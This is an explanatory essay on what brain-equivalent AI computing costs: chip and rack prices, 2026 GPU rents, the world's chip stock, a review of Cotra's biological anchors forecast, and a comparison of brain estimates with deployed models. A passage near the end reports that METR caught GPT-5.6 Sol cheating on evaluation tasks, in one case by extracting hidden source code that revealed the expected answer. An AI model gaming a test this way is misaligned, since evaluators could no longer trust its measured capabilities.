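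The last row uses Bank of America's lower estimate of $6 million a rack, as reported in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026). Bank of America prices Rubin's high-bandwidth memory at $18.40 a gigabyte. Bernstein expects about $53 in 2027, when Nvidia will be shipping Rubin in volume, and thinks Nvidia will pass the increase on to customers. The difference in memory prices accounts for only about $0.7 million of the $3.1 million gap between the rack estimates, so neither estimate is very reliable.

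The server and rack comparison also uses a 2023 price for the H100 but a forecast price for Rubin that assumes expensive memory. Even so, on Bernstein's figures, a complete Rubin system costs almost as much per 16-bit operation as an H100 server did in 2023.

The price is higher when the building is included. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre with 3,557 racks costs $47.3 billion, which comes to $185,000 per chip. At that price, a brain-equivalent costs about $46,000 at the BF16 peak, or $115,000 at 40% utilisation.

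### How fast computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI measured the trend by adding up the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them. The data cover 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Performance is in peak bit-operations per second, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Over those three years, the computing power a dollar could buy rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, the average price of a brain-equivalent therefore fell from about $29,000 to about $11,000.

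An exponential curve fitted to the quarterly figures rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that pace, the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. But price-performance actually grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on H100s, then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell.

An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 found slower growth. Based on the GPUs' rated speeds in 32-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s per dollar grew about 33% a year, doubling every 2.46 years. For the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it grew 40% a year, doubling every 2.07 years.

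The earlier study counts each model once, however few the manufacturer sold, and includes gaming cards. The later one weights each chip by spending, so its average improves when buyers switch to a better chip, even if no chip becomes cheaper. The 32-bit ratings leave out most of what tensor cores do, so a chart based on them misses a large part of the improvement that matters for AI. The popular chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) has this limitation and also leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings.

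The difference may also come from the period studied. The later study covers only three years, long enough to include just one big change of chip generation, and it begins just before a stretch of flat prices and ends soon after a jump. The difference may also be partly chance, because the confidence intervals for the doubling time overlap. The interval is 1.4 to 2.3 years in the later study and 1.5 to 3.1 years for machine-learning chips in the earlier one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

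Comparing Rubin with the H100 gives a rough test of how fast price-performance improves. Rubin supplies 8.8 times as many bit-operations per second and costs 2.7 times as much, including memory, so a dollar buys 3.3 times as many. The H100 began shipping in late 2022 and Rubin in 2026. Over four years, growth of 49% a year would give a factor of 4.9, and doubling every 2.5 years would give 3.0. The observed factor is closer to the slower rate, which is the safer choice for a forecast that covers several generations.

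### Why rents rose in 2026

Renting avoids the purchase, but it became more expensive during 2026. The best primary data come from SemiAnalysis, which has tracked rents since 2023 by polling cloud providers and their customers about contracts of up to five years, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*. gmt8press reports that SemiAnalysis' figure for one-year H100 contracts rose 38%, from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines short-term and contract rents, lists an undated current price of $2.82 for the H100 and an April 2026 price of $3.68 for the B200.

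More recent rental prices come from other measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives one index of completed rentals at smaller cloud companies and another of advertised prices. Its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" rents for late November without naming the index. 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports the list prices of the cloud company Nebius, which raised them by 17% to 21% in October.

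| Measure, in dollars per chip-hour | Date | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 | 1.70 | | |
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | 2.35 | | |
| Nebius list price | before October 2026 | 3.85 | 4.50 | 7.15 |
| Nebius list price | from October 2026 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 8.50 |
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | | |
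| Median advertised price (EconoTimes) | mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | | |
| Implied rent (EconoTimes) | 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | 6.88 | 9.52 |

Figures can be compared over time only if they use the same measure. Rents also vary between providers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s offered for between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour. The implied rent for the H200 looks doubtful because it is 2.3 times the H100's, even though the two chips differ mainly in memory and Nebius charges only 20% more for the H200.

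Rents can rise while the purchase price of computing falls. The purchase trend compares successive chips at the time of sale, while rent is what a customer pays for an hour on an existing chip. Normally a better new chip pushes down the rent of older ones, because customers can switch. If nobody can get enough of the new chips, customers compete for the old ones and the owners can charge more. By March 2026 providers had rented out almost all their GPUs, according to gmt8press, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

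An H100 bought for $26,000 in 2025 earns back its price in 21 months of constant rental at $1.70 an hour, or in a year at $2.95, excluding server and electricity costs. The buyer's price-performance is fixed on the day of purchase, but if the two rents are comparable, the renter's price-performance got 42% worse as the rent rose.

A newer chip can cost more to rent per operation than an older one. On the November figures, a B200 costs 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100 but is rated to do only 2.3 times as many operations per second, so each operation costs about 40% more. But at Nebius's prices, the B200 is 17% cheaper per operation. Customers may also be paying for memory, since a B200 has 192 GB and an H100 has 80 GB.

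The purchase data stop at the end of 2025, so they may also exclude a later change in prices. Bernstein reports that the price of flash memory rose 11.3-fold between April 2023 and May 2026. If memory makers keep raising prices, new systems' performance per dollar will improve more slowly than one would expect based on chip ratings alone.

### How many brain-equivalents exist

There is a shortage even though the supply of AI chips has grown very rapidly. Cheap brain-equivalents can transform an economy only if there are enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

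These totals are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates from each chip's dense 8-bit rating. For most chips sold so far, the 16-bit rating is about half the 8-bit one, so each H100-equivalent is roughly one brain-equivalent in BF16 and two in FP8. This won't hold for Rubin, whose 16-bit rating is less than a quarter of its 8-bit one.

The total for late 2026 has to be extrapolated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, 65.5% of the total, which implies about 4.5 million from all the companies it covers. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, companies sold another 22 million in the first nine months of 2026. Adding both figures to the September 2025 total of 15.5 million gives 42 million. Epoch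 AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and multiplying the September 2025 total by 2.6 gives a similar figure, 40 million.

If installation takes three months, about 40 million H100-equivalents should be running at the end of 2026. This estimate could easily be off by 25% or more in either direction.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Brain-equivalents of work, BF16 peak | At 40% utilisation |
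|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 16 million |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 160,000 |

Each row shows how many brains of that size the world's chips could match. Chips can run all year, about 8,760 hours, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so sixteen million brains' worth of computing would supply as many hours as 70 million full-time workers. At the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing, the same chips would supply as many hours as 700,000 workers, about the workforce of one large city. At the bottom, they would supply as many hours as 7 billion workers.

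Musk's 2024 guess that AI would overtake all humans within five years would require about 8 billion brain-equivalents, if each brain counts as 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 200 times the estimated BF16 peak of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026. Growth of 2.6 times a year would close the gap in about five and a half years, in 2032. The chips would cost about $90 trillion at the average price of late 2025, so that growth could not continue without much cheaper computing. The end-2026 stock could support large numbers of artificial workers if the brain figure is 10^15 or less and the software exists, but at 10^17 it could replace only a very small fraction of the world's workforce.

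### Rent and electricity against a wage

Whether anyone would use a brain-equivalent instead of a person depends on the hourly cost of each. At 40% utilisation in BF16, a brain-equivalent takes 2.5 H100s, which cost about $7.50 an hour at the November rent of $2.95 each. An employee who earns $60,000 for 2,000 hours of work costs $30 an hour before taxes and benefits, four times as much.

Electricity is a small part of this cost. An H100 draws up to 700 watts according to Epoch AI, and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips. The 2.5 H100s therefore need about 3.5 kilowatts, about as much as 180 human brains at 20 watts each. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein considers a high price, the electricity costs 53 cents an hour, and the rent normally covers it.

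Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 does about three times as much as an A100, which came out four years earlier. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site full of Rubin chips has annual costs of $1.3 billion for electricity and $7.9 billion for depreciation on a six-year schedule. Together these come to about $4.10 per chip-hour, or $2.60 per brain-equivalent hour at 40% utilisation in BF16, before interest and profit. The amount of power available is a harder limit than its price, because a company can't run chips that the grid can't power. By late 2025, AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

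The comparison with a wage is much more sensitive to the brain figure and the kind of program:

| Case | H100s | Cost of servers | Rent per hour | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.025 | $860 | $0.07 | $0.01 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 | $86,000 | $7.50 | $0.53 |
| 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10 | $340,000 | $30 | $2.10 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 250 | $8.6 million | $750 | $53 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, weights not shared between users | 150 | $5.1 million | $440 | $32 |
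| One byte for each of 10^14 synapses | 1,250 | $43 million | $3,700 | $260 |

The first four rows assume 40% utilisation in BF16. In the last two, memory sets the number of chips.

In the central case, correcting the price raises the popular $30,000 estimate to about $86,000 with servers, which a small company could still afford. The rent equals the $30 wage if matching the brain takes 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is well inside the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Above that figure, at late-2026 rents, matching an ordinary employee costs more than hiring one. An artificial worker that learned continuously and shared no weights with others would cost about 15 times the wage even at 10^15 FLOP/s, so it could replace only the best-paid people until its price fell a long way.

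## Running a system and training one

Every price so far is for operating a finished system. Someone also has to produce that system, and hardware that runs a model quickly can be hopelessly slow at training it. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, training it on 300 billion tokens took

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Running the model takes a third as much computation per token as training it, so the finished model could generate 900 billion tokens with the computation used to train it. One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 25 years to train the model. The essayist Scott Alexander (2022) estimated in *Biological Anchors* that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years.

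### A lifetime of brain computing

People need training too, and a brain estimate implies a figure for how much computing that takes. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy on transformative AI (TAI), allows 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central figure, the brain's total over that time is

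10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

An H100 at 40% utilisation in BF16 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the training takes about 700,000 H100-hours. At the late-November rental price of $2.95 an hour, it costs about $2.1 million. A single H100 would need 80 years, and 1,000 of them would need a month. Those 1,000 chips could then run about 400 brain-equivalents at once. A developer pays for training once and, unlike with an educated person, can copy the result onto as many chips as it has.

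Years ago, developers passed 10^24 FLOP in a single training run. The table uses Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, and Epoch AI's figure for Google's PaLM. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not published one.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes, at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
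| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known. Some developers disclose so little that Epoch AI has to infer training compute from benchmark scores. There may therefore be larger runs that no outsider has measured. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes of human brain computation.

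This result holds despite most of the uncertainty about the brain. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $200 million. Training Grok 4 took five times as much computation. The largest runs would fall short only if the brain ran at something like 10^21 FLOP/s, which would make a lifetime 10^30 FLOP.

### How much data people and models need

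Transformative AI did not arrive when training runs passed 10^24 FLOP. If the estimate for the brain is roughly right, then either current methods get less out of their computation than a growing brain does, or the brain starts with something that a new neural network lacks, and probably both are true.

The difference is clearest in how much experience AI systems train on compared with people. Cotra calculates that a person reading without a break would need about 100 lifetimes to get through GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. Someone who read for an hour every day for 32 years would get through less than a thousandth of them. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^12 FLOP for each second's worth of reading at human speed, far less than the brain's 10^15, but it processed far more text. Games show the same gap. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, while AlphaStar played for the equivalent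 of 400,000 years and OpenAI's Dota 2 system for the equivalent of 7,000.

Newer models use even more data. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, trained in 4-bit arithmetic, used 10 trillion tokens, over 3,000 lifetimes of reading. These totals overstate what any one ability requires, since a language model learns far more facts than any person knows, and developers keep adding data because it keeps helping. But they leave little doubt that people learn a new skill from fewer examples than a model needs in training.

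Cotra suggests that people can reason about what new information implies and change their minds to fit, whereas gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every example. Evolution may also give babies a head start, so that they are born with some grasp of faces, of how objects move and hold together, and of the structure of language.

That head start has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes. At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of 10^14 synapses take up about 59 terabytes, almost 80,000 times as much. The genome therefore can't specify each synapse individually, but it could hold a compact plan for wiring a brain and a good set of rules for changing it. If researchers could write down an equally good plan, roughly 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a human-level system. If they have to find the plan by search, as evolution did, the computation used in the search has to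 be added to that total.

### From a brain estimate to a training requirement

Cotra tried to estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train one model whose copies would amount to transformative AI. She puts most of her probability on estimates that start from the brain's computing speed and reach a total for training in four steps.

1. Running compute. She takes 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much as a person does in one second. This is ten times her central brain figure, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient than brains.
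2. Parameters. Existing networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10^14, similar to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Examples. Larger networks need more of them. Her central formula is 1,700 × *P*^0.8 for a network with *P* parameters, which comes to about two examples per parameter at this size.
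4. Task length. She estimates how many subjective seconds each example lasts.

The training compute is the FLOP per subjective second, times the seconds per example, times the number of examples. Cotra works through a small case: a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula calls for 6.5 × 10^10 examples, and each is an hour of play:

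10^11 × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10^10) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which Cotra thought was enough to explain why nobody had done it. Training GPT-4 used about as much computation.

### Why task length matters so much

Task length, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. One token may be enough for a model that predicts text, while it might take years for a model that runs a company. Cotra considered any length from one second to several years plausible and called task length her biggest source of uncertainty.

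Her case for long tasks is that a transformative system must learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and that gradient descent is unlikely to become that efficient. Developers would therefore have to use gradient descent to train a model that has a better learning method of its own, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution improved animals' ability to learn through differences in survival and reproduction, and each test lasted a generation, often months or years.

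There are several ways around this. A teacher can reward a step long before its results are known, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Some skills, such as the rules of addition, carry over from short problems to long ones. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. OpenAI's Dota player had a horizon of about two minutes, but it beat strong human players in a game that takes about twenty minutes.

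Any real system would learn from a mixture of short and long tasks, and Cotra shows how much the training requirement depends on the mix. Suppose task lengths increase in tenfold steps from one second to a billion seconds. A fixed share of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average task length is about 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. That is about 150,000 times as long, and the training requirement increases by the same factor.

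### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra split the range of task lengths into three and added estimates based on a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of evolution. These six "biological anchors" gave the report its nickname, Bio Anchors.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Times Grok 4's training compute | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 5% |
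| Brain-sized network, tasks of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20,000 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

The medians for brain-sized networks come from full probability distributions and are up to twenty times lower than the product of the central values.

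Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor's starting value of 10^24 FLOP by 1,000, which put the median at 10^27. She cited the many lifetimes of data that models already used, babies' head start, and a comparison by Christiano in which human-made devices cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to produce as their natural counterparts. She also ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to everything up to 10^27, because companies could have afforded such training runs and would have done them if they produced transformative AI. These last two changes raised the median to 10^28.

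The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with each parameter requiring training examples that last years. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. Mice have genomes about as large as ours, so if genome size were what mattered, a model the size of a mouse's brain that could learn new games would have cost only a few million dollars to train, but nobody had produced one.

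For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computing in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She took the typical animal to be a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s, and assumed 10^21 of them:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

She thought this was probably too much. By the same count, training AlphaStar took less computation than evolution performed in a second, and AlphaStar can do much more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution also used far larger populations than an efficient search would need, and it selected on a noisy signal, since luck heavily affects which animals survive.

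### From a requirement to a date

The rest of the method estimates when a developer could afford the computing. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling about every two years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years. In Epoch AI's summary, prices stop falling after a millionfold drop, and spending on one run can't exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

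Together these gave a probability of about 8% that the computing for transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra put her median at 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. The probabilities depended heavily on the inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her probabilities for 2036 as 2% on conservative assumptions, 18% on her best guess and 45% on aggressive ones.

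### How the forecast fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander compared these assumptions with later events. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data and projections to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Crox's numbers are for "effective compute", which is the actual computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

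Alexander finds that Cotra was close on spending and price. She estimated that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which matches Epoch AI's long-run estimate. On spending, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion at late-2026 rents and 40% utilisation. A company that owns its chips would pay less, but her figure for 2025 was the right order of magnitude. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, did much worse. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, they expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double only every 8.4 years. Putting their forecasts into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI to about 2090.

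Cotra left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

Cotra's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, she assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, but the actual factor was about 3. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown (2020). By 2019, the best classifiers needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, a famous 2012 network, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't measure it directly and improve it as they can a benchmark score. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

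Even the unadjusted halving time would have been too long, since efficiency that triples every year halves the requirement in under eight months. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements, while harder tasks left more room for improvement. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued for faster progress in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, but his best guess of 1.3 to 1.6 years was still about twice the actual halving time.

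Alexander writes that total effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra had forecast 3.6. He may be overstating her forecast, because her inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.1 to 2.6 a year. The 10.7 may be too low, because it includes a factor of only 3.6 a year for computing alone, and Epoch AI's measure for leading language models is about 5.

The effect on the dates is easy to work out. Start from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and apply a constant growth rate:

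| Growth in effective compute | Level at the end of 2026 | Reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year | 10^27 FLOP | 2040 |
| 10.7 times a year | 10^30 FLOP | 2031 |

The target is Cotra's median for nine-hour tasks, the anchor she thought most likely. Her own date was later than 2040, partly because spending growth slows in her model. Crox ran Davidson's model with the corrected inputs and got 2030. The higher rate may not last that long, though. Spending can keep multiplying for only so many years before it takes up a large part of the economy, and nobody knows whether algorithms will keep improving threefold a year.

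### Whether the anchors carry any information

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec, he says the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first can be estimated from a graph. He writes that "we know almost nothing" about the last, and ignorance of any one of the three would ruin the forecast.

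He does think that a good enough designer could match the brain with fewer operations. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do in sequence with fewer operations. Neurons are also noisy, and natural selection has had little time to refine general intelligence. These arguments show that the brain uses more operations than necessary, but they don't establish how many more, or when anyone will know enough to build a more efficient system.

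Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. Elsewhere he defended the method as a way of "bounding, not pinpointing" the date, which is a more modest claim and easier to support. Cotra gave a 90% probability that the total computation done by evolution, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI, and developers' progress with a tiny fraction of that amount supports her estimate. But the bounds are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, and the upper one is too high to be much use for planning.

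Alexander partly defends the anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He admits that this may have been luck. Critics replied that averaging guesses helps only if each guess has some connection with the truth. A rough estimate can still be useful when several inputs are each off by a factor of two, but not when one input is unrelated to the answer. Counting the nervous systems of worms, most of which had no part in producing human intelligence, seems to be that kind of input. If the same reasoning produced the other anchors, the canceling of the extremes is no reason to trust the anchors in between.

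The critics are right about the logic, but the middle anchor doesn't depend on the worms. It is based on a brain estimate supported by evidence, a measured relation between network size and data, and a guess about task length, which is the weak part.

Cotra measures a task's length by how much experience is needed to judge a change during training. Alexander thinks events have ruled out the shortest tasks, because AI systems can already do most things that take a person seconds and are still not transformative. But that evidence is about how long a job the finished system can complete. Language models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with some later training on longer problems, went on to do work that takes people hours. If anything, this supports Cotra's suggestion that training on short tasks can produce skill at longer ones.

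Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to overtake any forecast based on scaling up existing methods. Alexander sees no such break so far. The nearest candidate is the move since 2024 to letting models do much more computing before they answer, which he considers too small to count, though his critics disagree. By one estimate, GPT-5 took less than three times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier version took about 100 times as much as the one before, so a good part of the improvement must have come from something other than more computing in training. Whoever is right, letting models compute more before answering matters for the brain comparison because it moves some of the computing from training a system to running it.

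Cotra's extrapolations of price and spending therefore worked well, and the model would have given much earlier dates with a better figure for algorithmic progress. The anchors, the other half of the method, are still almost untested. Events have ruled out only the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which 10^24 FLOP is enough with whatever methods are available. Even a transformative system in the early 2030s would provide little evidence about the rest, because when effective compute grows about tenfold a year, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by only three years.

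## Checking the brain figure against AI systems in use

AI systems provide a way to check the brain estimate without neuroscience. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations a program performs, and anyone can see what it does. If a system does a task as well as a person while running at some number of FLOP/s, that rate is enough for that task.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model does about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so while it writes, its running compute is

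FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

Reflection AI's Beam has 23 billion active parameters, so it does 4.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Generating 50 tokens a second takes 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, use every parameter for every token and need more FLOP per token than Beam.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Share of 10^15 |
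|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 23 billion | 2.3 × 10^12 | 1/430 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 7 × 10^12 | 1/140 |
| A model with 10^11 active parameters | 100 billion | 10^13 | 1/100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4 × 10^13 | 1/25 |

Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed. The marketing-software company Improvado lists 68 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table counts only useful arithmetic, and a chip that serves a single user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

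Longer texts require more computation per token. In each layer, a process called attention compares the new token with every earlier one and then combines the stored results. This takes about 4 × layers × width FLOP per earlier token, where width is the number of values that represent a token in each layer. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which gives 2.6 million FLOP per earlier token. In a model of that shape, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once the text reaches about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes 19 times as much arithmetic as the weights, and the model uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, still a seventh of the central brain estimate. Designs that apply attention to only part of the text need less.

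The formula can also give too low a figure. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". A looped model passes each token through some of its layers more than once, so it uses more than 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

### Models of unknown size

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of their best models, but prices give a rough upper limit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour for an H100, $8 pays for 2.7 hours, or 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the price covers the cost, the model uses at most 3.9 × 10^12 FLOP per token, which corresponds to about 2 trillion active parameters.

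Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so it writes perhaps 88 tokens a second. At the ceiling on computation per token, that speed takes 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of the brain estimate. Cheaper chips or 8-bit arithmetic could raise the ceiling severalfold, while any profit margin lowers it. The model probably uses less than 10^15 FLOP/s to write, but outsiders can't be sure.

Models with published weights give firmer evidence because their sizes are known. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trail the best closed models by a few months to a year. If that lag still holds, they can now do roughly what the best closed models did in late 2025.

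### Long reasoning and many agents

Many models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. This increases the total computation for a task but leaves the rate unchanged, except that attention takes more computation as the chain grows. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens across nine test suites, almost four times the median for competing systems. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

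Those figures put an upper limit on the computing a task can have used. If all the money went on input, the cheaper kind of token, it bought 3.3 million tokens. Most of the tokens may have been input, because an agent that works with files and tools can read far more than it writes. A model with 10^11 active parameters would need 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP to process 3.3 million tokens, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in 11 minutes. At the ceiling of 2 trillion parameters, the same tokens would take the brain 3.6 hours, so the model would average almost five times the brain figure over its 45 minutes.

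Running agents at the same time multiplies the rate of computation. A hundred agents, each running a 10^11-parameter model at 50 tokens a second, together use 10^15 FLOP/s. If a team that size succeeds at a task, its success is not evidence that the task needs less computation than the central brain estimate.

Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens while testing GPT-6 Astra. For a model with 10^11 active parameters, 20 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 46 days of a brain's computing.

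### What the systems can do

The evaluation group METR measures AI agents' software ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has more than a hundred tasks, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person on tasks it gets right.

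In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks and few of them were very long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR now warns that its readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

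Cheating makes the measurement harder still. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The best models of late 2026 can probably finish many software tasks that take a person two working days, but there is no reliable figure for the upper limit.

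These systems are better at mathematics than almost everyone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

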